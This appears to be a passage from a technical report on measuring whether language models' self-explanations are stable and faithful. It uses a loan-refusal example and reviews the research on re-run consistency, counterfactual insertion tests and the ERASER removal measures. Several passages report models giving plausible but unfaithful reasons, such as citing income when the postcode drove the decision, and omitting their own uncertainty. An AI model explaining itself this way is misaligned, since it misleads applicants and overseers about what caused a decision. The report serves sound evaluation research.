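A low score is a fault only if the paraphrases mean the same thing. Riasat gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked each for the 20 most promising genes. The lists from two versions of the prompt had a Jaccard overlap of 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the instruction in one version was to weigh effect size together with statistical evidence, and in the other it was to rank mainly by effect size. A model that followed its instructions might well have changed its list, so 1.00 isn't obviously the best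 result.

### Altering the input slightly

Researchers developed the measures for altered inputs mainly for importance scores, before people routinely asked language models to explain themselves. Let x be an application written as a list of numbers on a common scale, and let E(x) be the list of importance scores that explains the decision on it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the nearby application x′ whose explanation changes most relative to the change in the application. In the notation used here, their local Lipschitz estimate is

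L(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars measure distance, and ε is the radius within which an application counts as nearby. Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

S(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the scores for income, employment and postcode are (0.41, 0.12, 0.02) for one application and (0.11, 0.52, 0.02) for another at distance 0.1 from it. The explanation changes by √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.5. If no other application within ε = 0.1 gives a larger change or a larger ratio of change to distance, then S = 0.5 and L = 0.5/0.1 = 5. In general, S can't exceed εL.

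Lower values mean greater stability, and an explanation that never changes scores 0 on both measures. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because random sampling of nearby inputs estimates it reliably, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite for some networks. Both measures depend on the single worst neighbour, so one odd point can determine the result. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative that averages over the neighbourhood.

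Explanations can change much more than the model's output. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, a tiny alteration to a photograph of a dog moved the classifier's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the map of important pixels changed markedly. But they say that no value of L, their measure of how much explanations differ between similar inputs, is ideal for every purpose, and they question whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. If a lender's model treats two neighbouring postcodes differently, a faithful explanation should change at the boundary.

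Stability checks on self-explanations face two further problems. First, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two free texts, so someone has to decide which applications count as similar. Second, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that similarity is a poor basis for evaluating language models, because the models can react strongly to small changes in a prompt. For data without a natural continuous scale, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a partial solution, which is to compare only examples that occur in the dataset.

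The other problem is that both formulas assume the same input always gets the same explanation, which isn't true when the model's output is sampled. If re-running an unchanged application typically moves the scores by 0.2, comparing two applications at distance 0.01 gives a ratio of about 20 even when the alteration had no effect. An analyst would need to average many runs for each application, or at least report the variation between re-runs alongside L.

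### Asking a different model

When two models give the same reason, that reason doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, but it may still not be a stable report of how either model decided, since each explanation is about a different network. Two models may both cite low income only because they learned from text in which lenders cite it.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scores how similar different models' answers are, using repeated answers from one model and random pairs of answers as reference points. A high score means that two models' answers differ little more than one model's repeated answers do. The score was 0.905 by embedding similarity but only 0.341 by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, so the models gave similar answers in different words.

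### Temperature

Lowering the temperature T raises re-run stability without changing how the model evaluates the application. Suppose again that "Refuse" scores one point higher than "Approve" at every temperature. If p is the probability of refusal, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.61 at T = 1, 0.79 at T = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at T = 0.1.

At temperature 0, the program takes the highest-scoring token each time, so re-running a prompt almost always gives the same output. A model that scores refusal a hundredth of a point above the alternative will refuse just as consistently as one that scores it ten points above. In Riasat's gene task, all three models ran at temperature 0, and each had a pairwise Jaccard overlap of 1.00 across ten runs of the same prompt, even though Gemini's list changed almost completely under the other wording.

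How much stability falls at higher temperatures depends on the model and the task. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) ran each prompt three times. Between temperatures 0 and 1.5, the answer consistency of Mistral Large fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on another. Another model's consistency fell only from 0.970 to 0.968, as we would expect if one answer was much more probable than the others in most cases.

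Explanations also tend to be more consistent at lower temperatures. *LIFT* (2025) had a language model rank the factors behind its predictions of driving risk among truck drivers. Over ten runs at temperature 1.0, the importance of some factors varied enough to make their order unreliable, but the order became more consistent as the temperature fell to 0.01. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), which uses language models to extract evidence for judgements of creativity, used a temperature of 0.2 because repeated extractions were most similar at that setting. This is a sensible way to make a tool reproducible, but the resulting stability is partly due to the choice of temperature.

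In practice, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text. Hosted services process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it can then differ too. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts a test by the company Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. The completions first diverged at around the 103rd token, so a one-word decision would be much less likely to vary than a long explanation. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

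Some models don't let the user set the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns an error when someone sets it for a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. A study that reports "temperature 0" for such a model may have run it at the default temperature.

### Prompt format and the embedding model

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) gave 12 models everyday decisions written in Korean and used embeddings to measure the similarity between ten answers to the same prompt. Asking for JSON, a format with labelled fields, raised mean similarity from 0.960 to 0.977. The gain disappeared when they removed the field labels and punctuation before computing the embeddings, because it had come from the labels that all the answers shared.

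Lee and Park compare each answer with the average embedding rather than with every other answer, which gives higher scores. For ten embeddings of equal length, a score of 0.96 on their measure corresponds to a mean pairwise similarity of about 0.91.

The format can also change the explanation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models whether two records described the same item and how important each field was to the answer. They used a plain request, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with ten worked examples. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, tau was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. All the models ran at temperature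 0, and the study's summary scores varied by less than 5% between repeated runs, so random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement. Some of it may be legitimate, since step-by-step reasoning can change how a model reaches its answer. But when a model scored individual words instead of whole fields, the ranking of fields implied by the word scores was often almost unrelated to the one it gave directly, which is harder to justify this way.

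The scale of the similarity score depends on the embedding model. Lee and Park found that embedding models designed for English scored nearly all the Korean answers close to the maximum, which hid a difference between prompts that a multilingual embedding model detected clearly. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.99 for every language model it tested, despite little overlap in wording, while another measure of meaning scored the same answers at about 0.5. A similarity of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts would score. For the loan, the bank could compare explanations of different applicants' refusals. If those score 0.95, a score of 0.96 for repeated runs of one application shows very little.

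A language model can judge similarity instead, but it has its own biases. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, changed the meaning of one sentence in a document and asked models how similar the two versions were. Some models gave lower scores when the change came early in the document, and placing the sentence among unrelated text raised the score in almost all settings.

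### What happens to the postcode

In the loan example, the postcode stays the same in every re-run, every faithful paraphrase and every copy of the application sent to another model. The results therefore can't show whether it causes the refusals, because none of these checks test what the model does without it.

Testing slightly altered applications comes closer to a causal test, because an alteration could change the postcode by chance. But the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity measure how much the explanation changes, not whether the decision does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concentrate on alterations that have little or no effect on the model's prediction. None of the four checks deliberately changes the postcode to see whether the decision changes.

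## Why can an explanation be the same on every run and still be wrong?

Even if the model gives the same reason a hundred times, it still matters that nobody has tested whether a different postcode would change its decision. Two invented loan models show why.

### Two models with identical re-runs

Model A decides by income and refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000. Model B decides by postcode and refuses anyone from certain districts. Both refuse an applicant who earns 24,000 and lives in one of those districts. When the bank asks why, each model gives low income as the reason in 94 of 100 runs and a short employment history in the other six.

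| Application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run 100 times | 100 refusals, income cited 94 times | 100 refusals, income cited 94 times |
| Income raised to 60,000, same postcode | Approve | Refuse |
| Different postcode, same income | Refuse | Approve |

Each re-run is a draw from p(y, z | x), the joint distribution of decisions and explanations for this application. If A and B have the same distribution, then any statistic the bank computes from the draws also has the same distribution for both, including answer consistency and every measure of explanation stability. A million runs would estimate the 94% more precisely but would not help the bank tell A from B. Whether income made a difference depends on p(y | x′), where x′ is the same application with a different income, and re-running x does not constrain p(y | x′).

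Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state it in general terms. Let o be everything an institution can observe, z a hidden mechanism and q(z | o) a theory of how the two are related. Then

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o),

and summing over z gives back p(o) for every choice of q. Theories that contradict each other about the mechanism can therefore fit the same observations perfectly. More observations of the same kind don't help. What does help is a justified assumption that rules out some of the theories, or evidence of a new kind, such as the decision on an application with a higher income.

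The weakest premise is that B would cite income exactly as often as A. B might sometimes mention the postcode if its explanations drew even slightly on how it decides. But the bank has only one model and doesn't know how often a faithful one would cite income, so it can't tell whether a figure of 94% comes from A or from a version of B that learned to imitate lenders' letters. Stability would be evidence of faithfulness only if faithful models gave stable explanations more often than unfaithful ones, and testing this requires experiments in which the real causes are known.

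Yeh and colleagues built a real pair of models like this. Their pictures had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained two classifiers, both more than 95% accurate, so that one relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. For the second, they often swapped the training image for one that didn't match its caption. Sixteen people then saw a picture, the prediction and a map of the important pixels, and said which half the model used. With three standard kinds of map they were right 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They were right 88% of the time with a map based on how the output responded to changes in each half of the picture. However, the researchers already knew which two halves to compare, whereas a bank would have to suspect the postcode before it could run the equivalent test.

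Interventions don't always identify a single explanation, either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found this in a tiny network that had learned XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even with full access to the network's internals, many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. That is a problem for claims about the process inside a model, but the weaker claim that income made a difference to this refusal doesn't depend on choosing among such explanations.

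### What averaging removes

Suppose an explanation gives a number for each factor: how much the probability of refusal would fall if that factor alone changed to some specified better value. Let t be the true effects, e the explanation from one run and m the average explanation over many runs. Then

average of ‖e − t‖² = ‖m − t‖² + average of ‖e − m‖².

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average explanation and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much single runs scatter around their average. The formula follows from writing e − t as (e − m) + (m − t), squaring it, and averaging over runs. The cross term vanishes because e − m averages to zero.

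In the loan case, suppose the true effects of income and postcode are 0.1 and 0.8. A stable explainer gives 0.9 and 0.0 on average, with a total variance of 0.01. Its squared bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so its expected squared error is 1.28 + 0.01 = 1.29. An unstable explainer is correct on average but has a total variance of 0.20, so its expected squared error is 0.20. The stable explainer would score better on a stability check because its variance is a twentieth of the other's, but its expected squared error is more than six times as large.

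Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten runs therefore barely reduces the stable explainer's error, which is now 1.281, or 64 times the other explainer's error of 0.02. The bank can estimate the variance from re-runs alone because it depends only on e and m. The bias also depends on t, and measuring t requires changing the income and the postcode.

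Stability still helps, because if two explainers have the same bias, the more stable one is closer to the truth on average. In this example, an unbiased explainer with a variance above 1.29 would do worse on a single run than the stable explainer.

Explanations in words can't be averaged, but the bank could take a majority vote, which can make the explanation less likely to be right. Suppose the postcode drove the refusal, and the model cites income in 60% of runs and the postcode in 40%. Someone who reads one explanation has a 40% chance of learning the real reason. A majority vote over 101 runs would be much more stable, but it would name income about 98% of the time and the postcode only about 2%.

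*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the balance between the two kinds of error in real models. It tested Qwen 3 models and found that inconsistent answers accounted for only 5% to 15% of the unfaithfulness in their explanations. The rest occurred even though the models answered consistently. This split concerns variation in the decisions, not in the explanations, so it doesn't quite match the one in the formula. The paper also notes that a perfectly faithful model would mention its own uncertainty when explaining an answer, and reports that no model ever did.

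A similar distinction applies to methods that examine a network's internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, such as variation across random seeds and datasets, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Standard statistical practice can deal with estimation error. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem because a larger sample will not change how well those explanations fit relative to each other.

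### Explanations that barely depend on the model

One sure way to make an explanation stable is to give the same one every time, whatever the model does. Such an explanation has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero, but Yeh and colleagues call it vacuous. The bank could write a program that attaches "income too low" to every refusal. The program would also score perfectly on re-runs and paraphrases, without needing access to the model.

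Yeh and colleagues don't conclude that stability is worthless. They pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which compares the change in output that the importance scores predict with the change that really occurs:

INFD(x) = average over I of (I·E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Here f(x) is the model's output, E(x) is the list of importance scores, and I is a random change to the input that the researchers choose to be large enough to matter. Unlike sensitivity, this measure depends on how the model's output changes when the input changes.

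Averaging an explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input smooths it. For one gradient-based method on images of handwritten digits, smoothing cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the explanation became both more stable and more faithful. On photographs, a similar method's sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but its infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. One way to understand these results is as a trade-off between bias and variance. Scores computed at one exact point can fluctuate more than the model's behaviour does, and modest averaging removes that fluctuation. Averaging over ever wider neighbourhoods moves the explanation towards a useless constant that is the same for every input. The theorem behind the method therefore guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the model's responses vary less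 between neighbouring inputs than the explanation's predictions do.

The same experiments show that ranking methods by stability can be misleading. One method chose its scores to minimise infidelity, so it had the lowest infidelity on both kinds of image. It was also the most stable method in the comparison on the digits, but on the photographs it was the least stable of seven, with a sensitivity of 1.33. Its infidelity there was 0.04, and no other method got below 0.15.

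Under some definitions, faithfulness and stability inevitably conflict. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, define a faithful explanation as one that matches the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, so the explanation has to change wherever the gradient does. They show that faithfulness, stability across inputs, smoothness across features and simplicity cannot all be maximized unless the model is linear. For loans, a linear model would give each factor the same weight for every applicant. This is consistent with the smoothing results, which use the infidelity measure. That measure leaves room for smoothing to improve on the raw gradient, which is already perfectly faithful if faithfulness means matching the gradient.

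Some respected methods give nearly the same explanation whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. The researchers kept the image the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

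A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but could only guess on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Some of the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model. A map can look sensible and stay the same because the object's outline is in the image, whatever the network does with it.

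Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began. A person who judged the map by its shape would have missed how much the explanation had changed.

Adebayo and colleagues' tests concern importance maps for images, and they don't transfer directly to self-explanations because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. But the principle of testing whether an explanation changes when it should still applies, whereas ordinary stability checks test whether it stays the same when it should. The explanation "income too low" fails a test for change if models A and B produce it equally often.

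### Agreement from shared beliefs

A self-explanation can also be stable because the model relies on common beliefs about what causes such decisions. Psychologists have long suspected that people do the same. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an interviewer suggested it.

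Another of their examples, an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, compared participants' reasons with observers' guesses. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor, judged her on four qualities and reported how much various details had influenced each judgment. The experimenters varied five details between groups, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, so they could measure the real effects by comparing the groups' judgments. Observers read only a summary of each detail, not the file, and predicted its influence.

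| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and observers agreed closely on all four judgments, but the participants were right about only one, and the observers did at least as well on that one (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were judging which causes seemed plausible, so their reports were accurate only when the plausible causes happened to be the real ones. They proposed that a person's report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction.

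If a language model explains its decisions in this way, a hundred re-runs are like a hundred observers who agree because they grew up with the same beliefs, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about measurement in general, that several indicators can agree because they share a bias.

In 1978, Smith and Miller argued that the central claim of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 study was unfalsifiable and that some of its statistical tests were inappropriate. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts their further objection that the study compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. If spilled coffee raised one reader's opinion and lowered another's by the same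 amount, both could report this correctly and still appear wrong because the average effect would be zero. Each correlation in the table also covers only five details. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may have denied some influences to avoid looking foolish.

The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection, because introspection is about a mental process, not its causes. This argument may defend the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it wouldn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know what caused the refusal.

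Research that compared participants with observers eventually stalled because the possible influences on a report were too hard to separate. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) instead asked 80 people which of two faces was more attractive, sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and their reasons differed very little from those they gave for real choices.

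The best recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each with nine listed attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers avoided the problem of group averages by estimating each person's weights from that person's choices. Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their average correlations were lower, by 0.17 in a comparison for homes and by 0.25 for films. People therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard. Their task was easier than reporting an unnoticed influence such as the position of a stocking, though,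 because the attributes were in plain view and participants knew in advance that they should pay attention to how they chose.

Language models have passed a similar test after special training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to follow randomly chosen weights when making decisions. The models' reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. For untrained models, which could only guess from common sense, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So a self-explanation can contain more than shared beliefs, although the training may have taught the models facts about themselves without enabling them to observe a decision as it happened. In both experiments, the evidence of self-knowledge is that the reports were more accurate than an outsider's, not that a person or model repeated them consistently.

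### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies both ideas to language models. Re-running a prompt tests what psychologists call test–retest reliability, and rewording it tests parallel-forms reliability. Both kinds of reliability can be high even when every result is wrong in the same way. A clinical thermometer in boiling water shows its maximum reading each time, and Lin warns that biases from training text are similarly reproducible.

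There is a mathematical link between the two. Suppose an explainer scores the importance of income in many applications. Write each score as X = T + e, where T is the average score over repeated runs of that application and e is random deviation. Reliability is the share of the variance across applications that comes from T:

ρ = var(T) / var(X).

Let C be the criterion, here the effect of income that the bank measures by changing it. If the random deviations are unrelated to T and C, then

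corr(X, C) = √ρ × corr(T, C).

A correlation can't exceed 1, so validity in this sense can't exceed √ρ, where ρ is the reliability. A reliability of 0.40 limits validity to 0.63. If the criterion is noisy too, the limit is lower. With a criterion reliability of 0.81, for example, the limit is √(0.40 × 0.81) = 0.57.

The bank can raise the limit on validity by averaging more runs. With ten runs, a reliability of 0.40 rises to 0.87 and the limit rises to 0.93. But the formula sets only a maximum. T, usually called the "true score", is the explainer's average report, so it includes any consistent mistake. If T is unrelated to the real effects of income, validity is zero even when ρ = 1. Measuring validity as a correlation also misses some mistakes. If an explainer overstated the effect of income by 0.5 in every application, its reports could still correlate perfectly with the truth.

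The stability scores that researchers report for explanations are usually not ρ, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly. A mean Jaccard overlap of 0.40 between the factors cited in different runs does not cap validity at 0.63, because Jaccard overlap isn't a ratio of variances. For example, the explanations from the program that writes "income too low" on every refusal overlap perfectly, but the program's reliability is undefined because its scores don't vary between applications, so var(T) and var(X) are both zero.

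## How can one test whether a stated reason changed the decision?

The bank has to change the income and run the model again to find out whether income affected the refusal. But one application is little evidence about the model's explanations in general, so researchers make many such edits and compare the factors that changed the decision with the factors that the explanations cite. They also have to choose the scoring method carefully, because an explanation that just repeats the whole application can get full marks under some methods.

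### Deleting what the explanation names

A removal test deletes the words that an explanation names, or deletes everything else, and records what happens to the decision. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ERASER* are both removal tests. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original decision on the full application x. Let r be the words that the explanation names, and x∖r the application without them. Then

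comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the lending model refuses with probability 0.90 on the full application, 0.88 without the income line, and 0.20 with only the income line. "Income too low" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.70, so it does badly on both. If the probability of refusal is 0.15 without the postcode and 0.85 with only the postcode, an explanation that named the postcode would have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.05.

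An explanation that highlights every word has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because p(r) = p(x). Its comprehensiveness is usually high too, because removing the highlighted words leaves the model with a blank form. The scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues set the length for each dataset to the average length of the passages people had marked. They also averaged scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

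Random highlights are a useful baseline because they don't score zero. For a classifier of film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the case, scored 0.187 and 0.093. Highlights based on attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words, were closer than LIME's to the passages people had marked. But their comprehensiveness was only 0.129, so they were more plausible than LIME's highlights but less faithful by this measure.

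Free-text explanations are harder to test by removal, because a reason such as "the applicant earns too little for a loan of this size" doesn't show which words of the input to delete. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea of sufficiency by building a new input from the explanation. In one of its datasets, e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When the researchers then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so the stated reason didn't lead the model to its original answer.

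Researchers could rebuild an input from the explanation for 39% to 45% of the test pairs, and the decision changed in about a fifth of those. An explanation that restated both sentences in full would also pass this test.

### Inserting a word and looking for it

Atanasova and colleagues also introduced the counterfactual test, which adds something to the input instead of taking it away:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its decision.
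2. Insert a word and run the model again.
3. If the decision changes, look for the inserted word in the new explanation.
4. If the word is missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

Because the inserted word is the only change to the input, the test doesn't require knowing how the model works. One original pair described a man in a black suit and "a tall person in a suit", and the model answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second phrase changed the answer to "contradiction". The new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of blue.

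The models in this study were versions of T5-base, a small language model, trained on human-written explanations. For each input, Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 insertions proposed by a second network and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. Depending on the version and the dataset, at least one insertion changed the decision for 57% to 67% of inputs, and the explanation omitted the inserted text in 49% to 88% of those cases. These rates depend partly on the number of insertions tried, since trying more per input would turn up more failures. The researchers warn against reading them as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

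One objection is that an inserted word may draw the model's attention to another part of the sentence, so an explanation that cites that part could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues accept that this can happen but expect it to be rare. They argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because adding it changed the decision. That demand is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to identify what changed the decision, but less so if it is supposed to describe how the model reached it.

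*The Probabilities Also Matter* pointed out a more damaging problem in 2024. An explanation that copies the entire input always contains the inserted word, so it scores 0% unfaithful whatever drove the decision. An empty explanation scores 100% unfaithful.

This makes some reported improvements hard to judge. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) applied the counterfactual test to self-explanations from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found 54.81% of the explanations unfaithful. Sampling 20 explanations and keeping the most typical one lowered the rate only to 49.74%. Giving the model a list of the five most important input words and asking it to revise its explanation three times lowered the rate to 36.02%.

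The revised explanations were also longer, which made them more likely to contain any given word. Length can't fully explain the lower rate, because written self-criticism produced even longer explanations but lowered the rate only to 47.58%. But the test excludes insertions that left the decision unchanged, so we don't know how often the revised explanations also mentioned words that didn't matter.

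### Penalising mentions of things that didn't matter

*The Probabilities Also Matter* proposed a remedy, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). It keeps every insertion, including those that don't change the decision, and asks whether explanations mention the influential words more often than the others. The size of an insertion's effect is the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before (P) and after (P′):

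TVD = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − P′(y)|.

If m is 1 when the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 when it doesn't, then

CCT = corr(TVD, m),

where the correlation runs over all the insertions. Using probabilities also avoids an oddity of the original test, which counts a shift from 49% to 51% because the decision changes but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

In one example, Llama 2 70B was given a description of a carriage "pulled by four horses" and asked to judge the statement that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted its answer probabilities by 0.7, and the explanation it gave was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. Because the inserted word had a large effect and also appeared in the explanation, this example raises the correlation between effect and mention.

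The two tests can rank explanations very differently. The scores below are for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them. ECQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in ComVE the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Dataset | Inserted word missing when the decision changed | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
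| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the correlational one. Its explanations tend to be wordy and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

The CCT needs the model's answer probabilities, which developers of commercial models don't always provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore replaced the size of the effect with a simple yes or no: did the decision change? The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient, so they call this version the Phi-CCT. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits with these results:

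| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Then

phi = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42.

The original counterfactual test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention 75% of the edits that mattered. The next row shows that they also mention 25% of the edits that didn't. If the explanations copied the whole input, all 100 edits would fall in the left-hand column. The score on the original test would rise to 100%, but mentions would have no correlation with effects because they would never vary. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected score on the CCT or the Phi-CCT can't be above zero unless its mentions depend statistically on the effects.

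The choice of which edits to count affects a score as much as the formula does. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapted these tests to pictures by removing one object from each photograph. Its yes-or-no score counts every unchanged decision as a pass. On the 100 edits above, that score would be 95%, and even an empty explanation would get 80%. The study's eight models averaged 89.5% to 95.1% on this score, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt, but their average correlations were only 0.129 to 0.303.

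That study also compared explanations written after the answer with chains of thought written before it. The post-hoc explanations had the higher correlation in all 16 comparisons, averaging 0.303 versus 0.200 on one dataset and 0.264 versus 0.129 on the other. This is surprising, since only a chain of thought can influence the answer.

Part of the gap may come from noise in the decisions. For one model, the researchers had the image editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything, and the answer probabilities still shifted. The shift was 36% as large as the one from removing an object when the model answered first, and 57% as large when it reasoned first. A larger share of the shift under chain of thought was therefore unrelated to the missing object, which would lower the correlation even if the text were equally accurate.

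### Length and scale

The phi coefficient has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how often the edits change the decision. Let TPR be the share of influential edits that the explanations mention (0.75 in the table), FPR the share of uninfluential edits that they mention (0.25), and k the ratio of influential to uninfluential edits (20/80). Siegel and colleagues show that

phi = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)].

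With the same two rates, phi would be 0.50 if half the edits changed the decision and 0.13 if only 1.4% did, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. When influential edits are this rare, mentioning a word that had no influence lowers the score more than omitting one that did, so the score favours short explanations. Siegel and colleagues confirmed this by asking models for explanations of different lengths and finding higher correlations for the concise ones. But influential edits are rare mainly because of the words the researcher chose to insert, and their rarity is little evidence of how well the model explains itself.

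They therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC, which plots TPR against FPR for each length setting and takes the area under the outline of the points. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, however rare the influential edits are. Instructions about length shifted models between mentioning too much and mentioning too little, but models trained to follow instructions didn't clearly achieve a better trade-off than models that had only been pretrained.

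The same study is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. The Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test, so the Phi-CCT loses little by not using probabilities. On every measure, larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations.

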